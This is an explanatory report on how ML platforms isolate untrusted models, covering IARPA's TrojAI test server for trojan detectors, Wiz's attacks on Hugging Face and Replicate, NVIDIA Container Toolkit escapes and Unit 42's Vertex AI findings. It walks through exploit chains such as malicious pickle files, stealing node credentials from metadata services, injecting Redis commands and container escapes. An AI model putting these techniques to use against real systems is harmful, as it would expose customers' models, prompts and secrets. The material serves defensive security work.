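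TrojAI's organisers expected from the start to run other people's code. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, launched the programme to study trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and later sets off with a trigger. For example, an image classifier with a trojan might misread any road sign with a red shape on it. Research teams wrote programs to detect trojans, and NIST, the US standards institute, tested those programs on models the teams had never seen.

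*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes the test server as running "somewhat untrusted code on government systems". NIST didn't inspect the submissions. Each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a Singularity container, a single file that runs without administrator rights. The team then uploaded the file to Google Drive and shared it with NIST's account.

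The server accepted no incoming connections. About every ten minutes it checked the drive for new submissions, and then processed each one as follows:

1. The host machine downloaded the container and copied it into a virtual machine.
2. The server disconnected the virtual machine from the internet and blocked its outgoing connections.
3. The detector examined the hidden models and wrote down its verdicts.
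4. The host copied the results out, released the virtual machine and calculated the score.

An attacker who escaped from the container would still have had to escape from the virtual machine to reach the host. Each virtual machine had its own GPU, processor cores, memory and scratch disk, so a hostile detector had few ways to reach another team's work.

NIST used this arrangement to keep the test models hidden, because teams that received them might have studied them by hand, and the programme's goal was to develop automatic detectors. In the first image round, in June 2020, teams received 1,000 models to practise on, while NIST kept 100 for the test and another 100 in reserve. Because the host calculated the scores after each run, the virtual machine didn't need a copy of the answer key.

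NIST sent each team the "relevant logs and plots" from its runs, which may have left a security gap. If the logs included text that the detector had printed, a dishonest team could have used them to get information about the hidden models, even though the test machine had no network. The report mentions no filter, though NIST may have chosen carefully what to send. NIST also provided a separate "smoke test" server where teams could debug their containers on public models, which reduced the need for detailed logs from real tests.

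Scores also leak a little information. A team could slowly work out which hidden models had trojans by changing its verdict on one model at a time and watching its score. NIST limited how often a team could submit to stop teams flooding the server, but the limit also slows this kind of guessing.

NIST also required each team to name a contact at its institution, which is a much stronger deterrent than a username, but a public leaderboard that did the same would lose many entrants. Capacity is another obstacle to copying TrojAI, whose server started with six virtual machines, four of which ran full evaluations. But a leaderboard of any size can download a model first, load it without a network connection and calculate the score on another machine, which would have been a reasonable answer to the Falcon request.

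### Who loads the models in 2026

The Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025. In the announcement on the hub on 14 March, burtenshaw recommended several community leaderboards, arguing that sharing the work was more sustainable than relying on one company. Sharing the work also requires more operators, some of them probably small, to decide how to isolate the models they test.

Under Community Evals, which replaced central testing on the Hugging Face hub in February 2026, a score is a few lines of text in the model's repository. Anyone can propose one for any model through a pull request, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*. The hub only has to read the text, which is far safer than loading weights, but a submitter can enter a false score without needing a malicious file. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) points out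 that Git records each submission, so readers can at least see who changed what.

Hugging Face gives a "verified" badge to results with cryptographic proof that the evaluation ran on its Jobs service using the testing framework Inspect AI. If the job loads the weights itself, code hidden in the model could alter the score before Hugging Face attaches the badge. *Evaluation Results* doesn't explain how Hugging Face guards against this.

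A pipeline can also avoid opening the model file by sending questions to a copy of the model that runs elsewhere. Hugging Face's current evaluation library, *Lighteval*, can test a model through an inference provider. The pipeline then receives only text, and the provider has to open the file.

EvalHub is a model evaluation service that companies can run on Red Hat's AI platform, not a public leaderboard. Users give it the address of a running model, since it doesn't accept weights. It starts a separate Kubernetes job for each test, and its isolation is well documented. Red Hat's *Evaluate LLMs with EvalHub* explains that each job's pod has two containers. One runs the test, which may include the user's own code, while the other holds the credentials and passes the results to the server.

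This setup is similar to keeping the bot's token in a separate process, which would have helped Hugging Face's converter. Hostile code in the first container can't simply read the credentials from that container's settings, but it could still report a false score, which the second container would forward like any other. It might also be able to misuse the second container's access to other systems, depending on which requests that container forwards.

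### Whether anyone has attacked a leaderboard this way

None of the sources here reports that an attacker compromised a leaderboard through a model file. The closest is a Hugging Face forum post, *Malicious code at top of huggingface leaderboard?*, which raises a suspicion about a small model at the top of MTEB. MTEB ranks models that turn text into numbers for search. The small model beat much larger ones, came as a pickle file and required remote code. The post suggests that an attacker could train a model on the test questions to reach first place, then wait for people to download it. The victims of such an attack would be the people who trusted the ranking. The post gives no evidence of malicious code in that model and asks, "Am I being paranoid".

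The lack of reports is some evidence against frequent, disruptive attacks. Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard opened public threads about individual failed submissions, so they would probably have noticed if someone had brought down the cluster or corrupted the rankings.

Quiet attacks could easily go unnoticed. Hugging Face's FAQ attributes most failed evaluations to submission problems such as corrupted files, so a failed exploit would have looked like another bad upload. Stolen answers would show up only as a surprisingly high score. Rerunning a suspicious model wouldn't necessarily expose a false score, because any hidden code would run again too. The operator would have to repeat the test with the scoring on a separate machine and check the model's individual answers as well as the total score.

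## Hugging Face's Inference API in 2024

In 2024, Hugging Face's Inference API, which ran the site's browser widgets, loaded any model that a user uploaded. It did this on a cluster shared by Hugging Face's customers.

Wiz tested how well this service isolated customers from one another and published the results in April 2024, along with findings about Spaces. The researchers also looked at Inference Endpoints, which gives a paying customer dedicated machines, but the attack they describe was on the Inference API.

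### From a model file to the cluster's secrets

The researchers started with a copy of GPT-2, because its repository already contained the settings that Hugging Face needed to run it. They altered the model's pickle file so that loading it would give them remote control of the process, then uploaded it privately. When they asked the Inference API for a prediction, it loaded the file and they gained control. Hugging Face's scanners could flag such a file, but the Inference API ran flagged files too.

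The researchers then built a more convenient version. It answered normal questions as usual, but if a question contained a certain keyword, it ran a command and returned the output as the model's answer. Blocking outbound connections would have stopped the first version, which had to connect to the researchers' computer, but not the second, which used only the API's ordinary replies. Refusing pickle files, or opening them only with PyTorch's restricted loader, could have stopped both.

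The code ran in a pod on Amazon EKS, a managed Kubernetes service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). From the pod, the researchers could query the host node's metadata service and obtain the node's AWS credentials. Wiz calls this a fairly common misconfiguration or insecure default, and had already used it as a puzzle in a public hacking game.

AWS chose the default for compatibility. In the newer version of its metadata service, a program has to request a token before it can ask for anything else. The reply carrying the token has a hop limit, the number of network steps it can travel before the network discards it. A limit of 1 is enough for software running directly on the node, but a pod normally has its own network, one step further away, so the reply never reaches it. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports EC2 Instance Metadata Service v2* (2020) announced a limit of 2 for new Kubernetes nodes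 so that applications in containers could use the service, which also gave hostile code in a pod the same access.

Setting the hop limit to 1 closes this route, as long as the administrator also turns off the older version of the metadata service, which doesn't require a token. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* recommends both settings, plus a network rule that blocks pods from reaching the metadata service as a second layer. Wiz gave Hugging Face similar advice about tokens and the hop limit. The limit doesn't stop a pod that shares the node's own network, so a service that parses untrusted files also has to keep them out of such pods.

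AWS has since changed the default for some customers. According to AWS's *Upgrade from Amazon Linux 2 to Amazon Linux 2023*, the limit on its current operating system for these nodes is 1 if the customer uses AWS's standard setup, but 2 if the customer supplies a custom system image. A company that builds its own images, perhaps to include particular GPU software, would still have to lower the limit itself. The main drawback of lowering it is that some applications rely on the node's credentials. AWS's replacement, EKS Pod Identity, supplies credentials to pods without going through the metadata service.

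The researchers next exchanged the node's AWS identity for a Kubernetes token. This required the cluster's name, which they tried and failed to guess. But the node also had permission to list the machines in the account, and a tag on those machines contained the name. This permission was another default. According to AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane*, nodes no longer need it in EKS Auto Mode, a newer option in which AWS manages the nodes. Removing the permission is sensible, but an attacker might still find the cluster's name elsewhere, since it isn't a secret.

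With the token, the researchers listed every pod in the cluster and read the secrets associated with their own pod. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, each node runs an agent that manages its pods and may read the secrets they use. If several customers' models run on one node, an attacker with that node's identity can therefore read secrets belonging to all of them.

An administrator can't just switch off a node's access to secrets, because the node needs them to start its pods. Giving each customer separate nodes would limit what an attacker could reach with a stolen identity. Keeping shared secrets out of any pod that loads an uploaded model would also help. But changing the metadata settings is a better first step, because it takes little work and applies whichever file format let the attacker in.

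### The build step in Spaces

Wiz didn't need a malicious model on Spaces, because the service runs users' own applications. A user can supply a Dockerfile, a text file with instructions for building a container image, from which a container starts. Some of these instructions take effect when the application starts, but others run earlier, on the machine that builds the image.

Wiz first ran code in the finished application and found the environment restrictive and well isolated. It then ran code during the build. The build machine was connected to Hugging Face's internal registry because it had to save the finished image there. But the registry also held other customers' images, and Wiz found that the build step could download or overwrite all of them.

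Even good isolation of the running application does not prevent this. Isolation limits what an application can do to other applications, but if an attacker has replaced the image, the owner's container starts the attacker's version, which would also receive any secrets the owner had stored for the application. Hugging Face's Safetensors converter was itself a Space, with the bot's token in its settings. If the converter's image was in the same registry, an attacker might have been able to get the token without sending the converter a malicious model.

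Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries and limiting who can reach them. Each customer would also need a different login, because if every build used the same one, a hostile build could still overwrite everyone's images. A build needs to write only its own image, and to read only earlier versions of that image and the public images the build starts from.

Spaces isolated its running applications well, but testing only those would have given the false impression that the whole service was well isolated. A service has to check isolation separately for scanning, building, loading and serving uploads. A stage that users never see, like the build, can easily have broader access than the running application because it has to connect to internal systems.

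### What Wiz demonstrated

Wiz later made stronger claims about this work than in its original report. In April it wrote that its researchers "could gain" access to other customers' models. An entry in its incident database says they did gain access to other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. In an interview before the Black Hat security conference in August, the researcher Hillai Ben-Sasson said, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). That figure covers Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP combined, and the article doesn't break it down by provider.

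| Claim | What Wiz published |
|---|---|
| A model file ran code on the Inference API | Demonstrated |
| The code obtained the node's identity and listed the cluster's pods | Demonstrated |
| The node's identity opened secrets | Demonstrated for secrets associated with the researchers' own pod |
| An attacker could read other customers' models | Judged possible in the April report; later stated as done, without the steps |
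| A build could overwrite other customers' images | Access found; no report that Wiz overwrote any |
| An attacker could spread malicious code through customers' Spaces | Judged possible; the incident entry says "theoretically" |

The April report is the safest source because it shows how the researchers got as far as the secrets. They may well have gone further, but security researchers have good reason to stop before opening customers' data, and the later statements don't make clear how much of that data came from Hugging Face.

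Wiz also writes that it used "container escape techniques", but none of the steps it describes for Hugging Face exploited a flaw in the kernel or the container software. The researchers used the pod's network access to request powerful credentials.

In the same interview, Wiz's technology chief, Ami Luttwak, drew the broader conclusion that containers aren't a secure enough barrier between tenants. That may be right, but the Hugging Face work is weak evidence for it. As in the July 2026 breach, a virtual machine with the same network access would have had the same problem. His other point, that container services are prone to misconfiguration, fits this case much better.

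### Hugging Face's reply

In a post published alongside Wiz's report, Hugging Face confirmed that the researchers had found shortcomings in its sandboxes and run their own code there. The company said it had resolved all issues related to the exploit and done significant work to segment and secure the areas where models run. Hugging Face didn't mention the metadata service or the registry in the post, so outsiders can't match the fixes to the individual findings.

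Much of the post is about pickle. Hugging Face saw three options: ban the format, do nothing, or allow it and reduce the risk. It chose the third "for now" because many people still used pickle, often for tests or other low-risk work where a familiar format appealed more than a secure one. Its listed precautions included scanning, warning labels and support for Safetensors, and it called the arrangement a burden on its engineers. It also complained that large technology and security companies had contributed little, although it credited Microsoft with helping to build PickleScan.

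A ban would have made many existing models unavailable, so the choice is understandable for a site where people share files. But Hugging Face could have left flagged pickle files available for download and refused to load them on its own cluster, an option the post doesn't list among its three. The files' owners would have lost little more than a browser demonstration.

The focus on pickle also leaves out the Spaces finding, which was half of the research and didn't involve pickle. Banning pickle would still have left the metadata service open to anyone who got code into the pod another way, such as through a flaw in Keras.

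The post quotes a warning from Nicolas Patry, who created Safetensors, that pickle might lose support in the near future. That hasn't happened. Qin and colleagues found thousands of pickle-based files in popular repositories created as late as the first half of 2026.

Hugging Face had also become a Wiz customer, using Wiz's products to find vulnerabilities and check that its cloud systems were configured securely. The two companies' accounts agree on the main facts, but neither is an impartial judge of how well the repairs worked. Hugging Face says it runs several Kubernetes clusters across more than one cloud provider. An administrator has to apply a setting like the hop limit on all of them. In July 2026 an intruder reached the metadata service from one of Hugging Face's dataset workers, so either the 2024 repair never covered those workers or someone later undid it.

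### Who loads community models in 2026

The old Inference API still exists under the name HF Inference. Since July 2025 it has mostly run smaller models, such as text classifiers and early language models like GPT-2, on CPUs, according to Hugging Face's *HF Inference*. It is now one of 18 services in the partner table in Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*. The others are outside companies, and Hugging Face forwards users' requests to them.

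Hugging Face has since handed over part of the routing as well. On 16 November 2026, it began sending language model requests through OpenRouter, a company that distributes them among more than 80 providers. Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026) announced the change in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces to make open-weight models easy*.

The outside providers register their chosen models with the hub, according to Hugging Face's *How to be registered as an inference provider on the Hub?*. If no provider serves a model, a visitor can press a button to request support, which Hugging Face says depends on enough interest. Hugging Face's overview, *Inference Providers*, puts the number of available models in the thousands, while the hub has more than 3 million models in total, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026).

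This selection makes Wiz's first step much harder to repeat, because an attacker would have to make a model popular enough for a provider to choose it, or tamper with one that providers already serve. But a malicious file that got through might run at several companies, each with its own isolation. Default routing is based on measures such as speed, so a user who cares about isolation has to choose a provider by name.

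Inference Endpoints still lets paying customers deploy models on infrastructure that Hugging Face manages, and HF Inference now runs on it too. Hugging Face describes that infrastructure as dedicated, which could mean a separate node or a separate cluster. With a separate node, someone who stole the node's identity would not be able to get other customers' secrets, but in 2024 a stolen node identity was enough to list every pod in the cluster.

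## Replicate's shared network and the NVIDIA container escape

Replicate also runs models for its customers. A customer with a custom model uploads a whole container image, not just a model file. The image includes the weights, the code that loads them and the libraries the code needs. Replicate's tool, Cog, builds the image and adds a small web server that answers requests, according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*.

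Most defences that suit a converter or a hub don't help Replicate. An attacker doesn't need to hide code in a pickle or find a bug in a parser, because Replicate's service is to run customers' code. Replicate could scan images for known malware, but it would still have to assume that some customers are hostile. Other customers are safe only if hostile code can't reach anything that belongs to them.

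### The helper container's connection

Wiz tested this by uploading a malicious Cog image and running commands in it through Replicate's normal interface. The researchers had full administrator rights inside their container, which ran in a Kubernetes pod on Google's cloud.

Replicate had sensibly left the pod unprivileged, so the researchers had no easy way to escape to the node. It had also given the pod no Kubernetes account, so they couldn't query the cluster for other pods or secrets.

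The researchers then noticed an open network connection belonging to a program they couldn't see. The program was running in a second container in the same pod. Containers in a pod share a network, which Wiz says development teams often don't realise. Replicate had also left the customer's container with the privileges needed to capture and forge traffic on that network.

The helper was connected to Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. The connection was unencrypted, so the researchers could read the traffic and work out that Redis held a queue of requests and model responses for many customers.

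Redis required a password for new connections, and the researchers didn't find one in their pod. But the helper had already logged in, so they inserted their own commands into its connection, and Redis ran them as if the helper had sent them.

For the final test, the researchers used their own second Replicate account as the victim. Each request in the queue contained the user's prompt, a model identifier, some details about the user, and a web address for progress updates. The researchers changed that address in the second account's request to a server they controlled, which then received the prompt and the model's output. They showed that the server could also alter the output.

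| Claim | What Wiz published |
|---|---|
| A customer's container could send commands to the shared queue | Demonstrated |
| An attacker could read another account's prompt and output | Demonstrated between two of Wiz's own accounts |
| An attacker could alter another account's output | Demonstrated in the same test |
| The flaw exposed the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers | Inferred from the queue's contents |
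| An attacker could query other customers' private models | Judged possible |

The last two claims are plausible, since someone who controls a shared queue can probably see and add requests for any model that uses it. Wiz's choice of victim also makes this better evidence than its Hugging Face work, because the researchers proved they could cross from one account to another without reading a stranger's prompts.

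### Replicate's repair

Replicate fully mitigated the flaw within 24 hours, according to its post *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning. The company encrypted all internal traffic and removed some network privileges from the containers that run models. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Encrypting the Redis traffic or removing the network privileges would probably have stopped Wiz. With encryption, the researchers couldn't have read the data they captured, and Redis would have rejected anything they inserted. Without the privileges, they couldn't have captured or forged the traffic. Making both changes is useful because one still works if someone accidentally undoes the other.

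Neither change altered the queue, which still held many customers' requests, and Replicate's own software still needed a password to use it. Starting with the quick fixes was reasonable because splitting up a central queue takes much longer than a day. But Wiz reached the same queue again by exploiting a flaw in software that Replicate hadn't written.

### Why giving a container a GPU is risky

A container can't use a GPU on its own, because the driver that controls the GPU is on the host machine. A program in the container needs access to the driver and to libraries that match the driver's version. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides both when the container starts by mounting them, which makes files on the host appear inside the container.

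The toolkit runs this code on the host with high privileges. Wiz's technical account explains that the code runs while the container is starting, before some of the container's restrictions are in force. The toolkit also has to work with files inside the container, which on a service like Replicate were supplied by a stranger. A mistake at this point can give the stranger access to the host.

### The flaw of 2024 and its incomplete patch

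Wiz found such a mistake in 2024 (CVE-2024-0132). For compatibility, the toolkit let a container bring its own copies of some libraries for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. The toolkit first checked that every path stayed inside the container, then mounted the files one at a time. But each mount could change what the remaining paths referred to, so with a specially prepared image, a path that had passed the check could lead to the host's file system by the time the toolkit used it.

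Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The general fix is to check and use a file in one step, or to ensure that nothing can change in between.

The escape gave the researchers read-only access to the host's files. But they could still communicate with the host's container software, and they used it to start a privileged container, which gave them full control of the machine.

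An attacker who exploits a pickle loader normally can't use this flaw directly, because it requires control of the image a container starts from. A service that loads uploaded weights in an image it built itself is therefore much less exposed than Replicate. The attacker would first need a way to supply or replace an image, such as the registry access that Wiz found behind Hugging Face's Spaces.

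NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 of the toolkit on 25 September 2024, 26 days after the first report, according to The Stack's *Critical NVIDIA container bug is an ‘old school’ risk to AI workloads*. Trend Micro found in October that the patch was incomplete and a specially made container could still reach the host's files. Versions up to 1.17.3 remained vulnerable in their default configuration, so administrators who had updated promptly were still exposed until version 1.17.4 came out in February 2025.

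The second patch, for what was now CVE-2025-23359, was more cautious. By default, the toolkit no longer mounts the container's own CUDA libraries in the usual library folder, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025). Administrators can restore the old behaviour, but Wiz advises against this in production. The change seems better than adding another check, because most services lose little and the toolkit no longer has to handle those files safely.

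### The flaw of 2025

The next escape, CVE-2025-23266, had a simpler cause. The toolkit prepares a container by running hooks, small programs that start at set points in the container's life. One hook ran on the host with high privileges but took some of its environment settings from the container image. Some settings can change which code a program runs, so an attacker who built the image could make the hook run their code on the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that the attack involved no memory bug and needed only a very short build file.

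This hook, too, existed to support CUDA compatibility libraries. Users who couldn't update could protect themselves by turning it off.

Wiz reported the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack widely used products. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) classifies it as a local flaw, which an attacker can use only after gaining the ability to run code on the target system. That requirement is a real obstacle on a company's private server but hardly limits attackers on a GPU cloud, where any customer can pay to run code.

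These flaws, and a similar one from 2026, affect the following versions. The GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for managing GPUs in Kubernetes clusters, can install the toolkit.

| Flaw | Made public | Toolkit versions affected | GPU Operator versions affected | Toolkit version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Up to 1.16.1 | Up to 24.6.1 | 1.16.2, but incomplete |
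| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Up to 1.17.3 | Up to 24.9.1 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Up to 1.17.7 | Up to 25.3.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Up to 1.19.0 | Up to 26.3.1 | 1.19.1 |

These figures come from NVIDIA's advisories and from notices that repeat them, including CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024), an alert from the UAE Cyber Security Council, and AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory*. For the 2025 escape, Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable. NVIDIA's own record, published in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), lists only versions up to 25.3.0 as vulnerable, and AhnLab gives 25.3.1 as the fixed version.

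The 2026 flaw is another time-of-check to time-of-use error, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*. NVIDIA rated it 8.5 out of 10 in the record that Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) reproduces. The toolkit still had the same general type of mistake two years after Wiz's first report, so a provider can't assume that the latest patch will be the last.

Changing the configuration doesn't reliably avoid these flaws either. The Container Device Interface (CDI) is a newer, standard way to describe devices such as GPUs to container software. It bypassed the faulty code of 2024, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) lists setups that use it as unaffected. But the 2025 flaw did affect CDI in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, so an administrator who had switched to CDI and then put off updating could still have been vulnerable.

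Wiz also tested the 2024 flaw against gVisor, a Google sandbox that handles many of a container's requests itself instead of passing them to the host's kernel. The toolkit still mounted the host's files into the sandboxed container. The final step to full control needed changes on some versions of Linux, so gVisor made the attack harder but did not prevent the escape.

### One flaw, three providers

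Many GPU clouds rely on the toolkit, so the 2024 flaw gave Wiz a way to compare them. Wiz researchers Hillai Ben-Sasson and Andres Riancho presented the results at several conferences in 2025, including Black Hat, where their talk was titled *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (2025). Ben-Sasson told reporters at Black Hat that any cloud provider was vulnerable, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025).

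SiliconANGLE also reports that the flaw fixed in July 2025 put data at risk in 37 percent of cloud environments. The figure probably counts environments that contained the vulnerable software. Many of those would never run a stranger's container, so the figure doesn't measure how many an outsider could have broken into.

Breaking out of a container also gave the researchers very different amounts of access at different providers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe attacks on Microsoft's Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate in the abstract for a related talk, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. The impact was minor at one provider, the researchers' movements through the system alerted the defenders at another, and the researchers took over the entire service at the third.

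A published summary of the talk by Ben-Sasson and Riancho reports no access to other customers at Azure Container Instances, limited exposure and active detection at Replicate, and full compromise at Paperspace, DigitalOcean's GPU service. The abstract doesn't link these outcomes to specific providers.

At Paperspace, the researchers escaped to the node and found powerful Kubernetes credentials in its files. Their Black Hat slides, published by Ben-Sasson and Riancho, show that they could use these credentials to list more than 700 machines and retrieve a secret, which appears to belong to their own test container. The slides also describe customers' secrets, source code and models as accessible, but don't show how much of this the researchers opened.

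The node needs some credentials to do its work, but not ones that give access to the whole cluster. With more limited credentials, the container escape might have let the researchers reach only the customers on one machine, which would still have been serious but much less so.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), SecTor's abstract for a later version of the talk, attributes the providers' different outcomes to their architectures, since the flaw was the same in each case. The researchers compared only three providers, chosen as contrasting examples, so the comparison can't show which design choice mattered most. It still shows that a provider can limit the damage from a flaw nobody has patched yet.

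The NVIDIA container escape supports Wiz's argument about containers much better than the Hugging Face research did, because the researchers broke out of the container itself, and the provider couldn't have prevented that by configuring Kubernetes more carefully. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

There is little evidence that criminals have used these toolkit flaws. In NVIDIA's record for the 2025 escape, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation, but it made that assessment within a day of the record's publication. The South Korean provider NHN Cloud reported in December 2026 that intruders had exploited flaws in other NVIDIA software, the GPU drivers, to breach containers and a hypervisor, the layer that separates virtual machines, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026).

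### The same queue twice

At Replicate, Ben-Sasson and Riancho again uploaded a malicious Cog container. This time they escaped to the node, searched its files and found a password for the central Redis database. An attacker could have used the password to read and interfere with prompts and outputs for public and private models. The slides present this as potential impact, so they aren't evidence that the researchers read other customers' data.

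| | January 2024 finding | NVIDIA escape |
|---|---|---|
| **How far the code got** | The customer's own container | The node |
| **How it reached the queue** | Through the helper's open connection | With a password found on the node |
| **Effect of encrypting traffic** | Stops it | None |
| **Effect of removing network privileges** | Stops it | None |
| **What it exposed** | Prompts and outputs, which it could also alter | The same |

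Encryption protects data from someone listening between two programs, but not from an attacker who controls the machine one of them runs on, because the password is on that machine too. The researchers also didn't need the network privileges that Replicate had removed, since they could now log in to Redis directly.

Replicate's first repair was still useful. It very quickly closed the route that Wiz had reported, and an attacker who wanted the queue afterwards needed a container escape, which is much harder to find than a shared network. But the queue remained as valuable to an attacker as before.

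Giving each customer a separate virtual machine would have stopped this attack only if the helper and its password stayed outside that machine. If Replicate had put the whole pod inside the virtual machine, an attacker who escaped from the container would still have found the password, but would not have found other customers' containers.

Restricting each helper's login to requests for its own model would have helped in both cases. Wiz's inserted commands would have failed in January, and the password on the node would have opened only the queues of models running there. Replicate would have had to create and revoke a login for every model, and customers add models all the time, but software can do this routinely. The restriction would have protected other customers' prompts without anyone having to predict the next flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit.

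Replicate's defenders seem to have noticed the second intrusion in progress. Detecting an intrusion early can keep it from lasting days, but it can't protect prompts the attacker has already read.

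## Uploading custom models to Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock

Google and Amazon both let customers upload their own models and serve them from the cloud, but Amazon restricts the uploaded files much more. On Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, a customer can upload a pickle file or specify the container image for running a model, and the platform runs whatever code they contain. Amazon Bedrock's Custom Model Import feature accepts only weights in the Safetensors format, for architectures that Amazon already supports.

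Running a customer's code is reasonable if the code can harm only that customer. On Google Cloud, a project groups a customer's data, machines and permissions. Vertex AI runs an uploaded model in a separate project owned by Google, called a tenant project, rather than in the customer's own project. The software there needs some access to the customer's files. The damage a hostile model can do depends on how much access Google gives it.

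### A poisoned model among a company's own

*ModeLeak* was published in 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes an attack that starts when a data scientist unknowingly downloads a poisoned model from a public repository and deploys it on Vertex AI, where the data scientist's employer also runs its private models.

The researchers simulated this in a test project. They changed a model to start in their own container image, then imported and deployed it. Their code ran under a service account (an identity for software) named `custom-online-prediction`. The account had read-only access, and their attempts to create, delete or run anything in the Kubernetes cluster failed.

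The account needed only read access to steal models. It could list the pods in the tenant project's clusters and download the container images of every model deployed from the test project, including those that other teams had deployed. It could also copy all these models from the tenant project's Google storage buckets.

Some buckets contained adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. In the researchers' example, the export button for the tuned model was disabled in Google's console, so the poisoned model could take an adapter that its owner couldn't download there. A company may have trained an adapter on confidential data, and a competitor with a copy could reproduce the company's tuning.

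*ModeLeak* also describes a flaw that didn't involve a model file. Customers can run their own training code on Vertex AI as a "custom job". Any user with permission to create these jobs could act as a Google-managed account that, by default, had access to all the project's storage buckets and to its tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. An employee with only that permission could therefore read data the company hadn't meant to share with them. The researchers also used this flaw to download images from Google's internal repositories, but couldn't tell how much this exposed.

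Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 doesn't describe the repairs or list affected versions, and since the flaws were in Google's own service, customers had no software to update. The researchers advise companies to keep test and production environments apart and to let very few people deploy models next to sensitive ones. This is still good advice, because a poisoned model in a separate test project should have access only to test models.

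### A storage bucket that a stranger could claim first

The second finding is an attack that required no mistake by the customer. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how an outsider could replace a company's model while the company was uploading it.

Developers usually upload models with Google's Python library for Vertex AI. The library first copies the model to a storage bucket, and Vertex AI reads it from there. If the developer didn't choose a bucket, the library generated a name from the project's ID and the region of the data centre. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so a stranger who worked out the name could create that bucket first, in their own project. The library checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it would upload the developer's model to the stranger's bucket.

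The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file before Vertex AI read it. Unit 42 used a program that ran whenever a file arrived in the bucket. It detected the new model after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it after 1.4 seconds. Vertex AI then read the replacement, and the victim received no warning. When the victim deployed the model, the serving container opened it with joblib, a Python library built on pickle, and the attacker's code ran.

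The attacker needed a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. Timing was a bigger obstacle, because the attack worked only if the victim left the bucket setting blank and didn't already have a default bucket in that region. The default settings would therefore have exposed a new customer, or an existing one expanding to another region, but not a company that had been uploading models to the same region with those settings for years.

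Unit 42 confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the library, the latest at the time. Those are the versions it tested, so older ones may well have the same problem. Google released two fixes after receiving the report on 5 March 2026:

- **Version 1.144.0 (31 March)** adds a random string to the bucket's name, so a stranger can't predict it.
- **Version 1.148.0 (15 April)** also checks that the bucket belongs to the customer.

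The faulty code ran on customers' machines, so Google couldn't repair it for them. The Hacker News (2026) recommends checking the library's version in notebooks, automated build jobs and training pipelines as well as in production. Developers can also specify a bucket they control, which avoids the automatic name.

The Hacker News reports that Unit 42 saw no real attacks using the flaw. Neither Unit 42 nor Google had listed a CVE number for it when the article appeared. Many companies find outdated software by comparing their installed versions with a CVE database, and that check would have missed this flaw.

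In February, Google had patched a similar bug in Vertex AI Experiments (CVE-2026-2473). It also involved predictable bucket names and let an attacker run code in other customers' environments. If Google then searched the rest of its Vertex AI code for the same pattern, it missed the upload function. Unit 42's researchers found the bug there partly by having a language model look for cloud resources whose names depended on predictable inputs.

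Banning pickle would have solved only part of the problem. A Safetensors file wouldn't have run the attacker's code when Vertex AI loaded it, but the victim would still have sent the model to the attacker, who could have kept a copy and returned altered weights. If the library had calculated a checksum (a short fingerprint of the file's contents) before the upload, Vertex AI could have checked it before loading the model and detected the swap in any file format, though this wouldn't have prevented the theft.

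### What the stolen token opened

The attacker's code requested an access token from the serving container's metadata service, much as Wiz's researchers had done at Hugging Face. The token belonged to a service account with the same name as the one in *ModeLeak*. With it, Unit 42 could read the files of other deployed models in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. The token also gave access to logs containing the names of clusters and other deployments.

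It also reached the customer's own project, where the researchers could list the names of BigQuery datasets and tables and see which accounts had access to them. They don't report reading the data in the tables.

Code in one deployment could therefore still copy another deployment's model in 2026, although Google had fixed *ModeLeak*. Perhaps the earlier fix removed only some of the account's permissions, or a later change restored them. Unit 42 doesn't discuss the connection. An account that serves one model needs to read that model's files and write its own logs, but it probably doesn't need access to anyone else's.

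The two reports describe failures at different boundaries:

| Attack | What the attacker could do | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom job, 2024 | Read a project's data with a single permission | Within one organisation |
| Custom job, 2024 | Download images from Google's internal repositories | Between customer and Google |
| Poisoned model, 2024 | Copy the organisation's other models | Within one organisation |
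| Swapped upload, 2026 | Run code in a stranger's serving container | Between tenants |
| Stolen token, 2026 | Copy the victim's other models | Within the victim's organisation |

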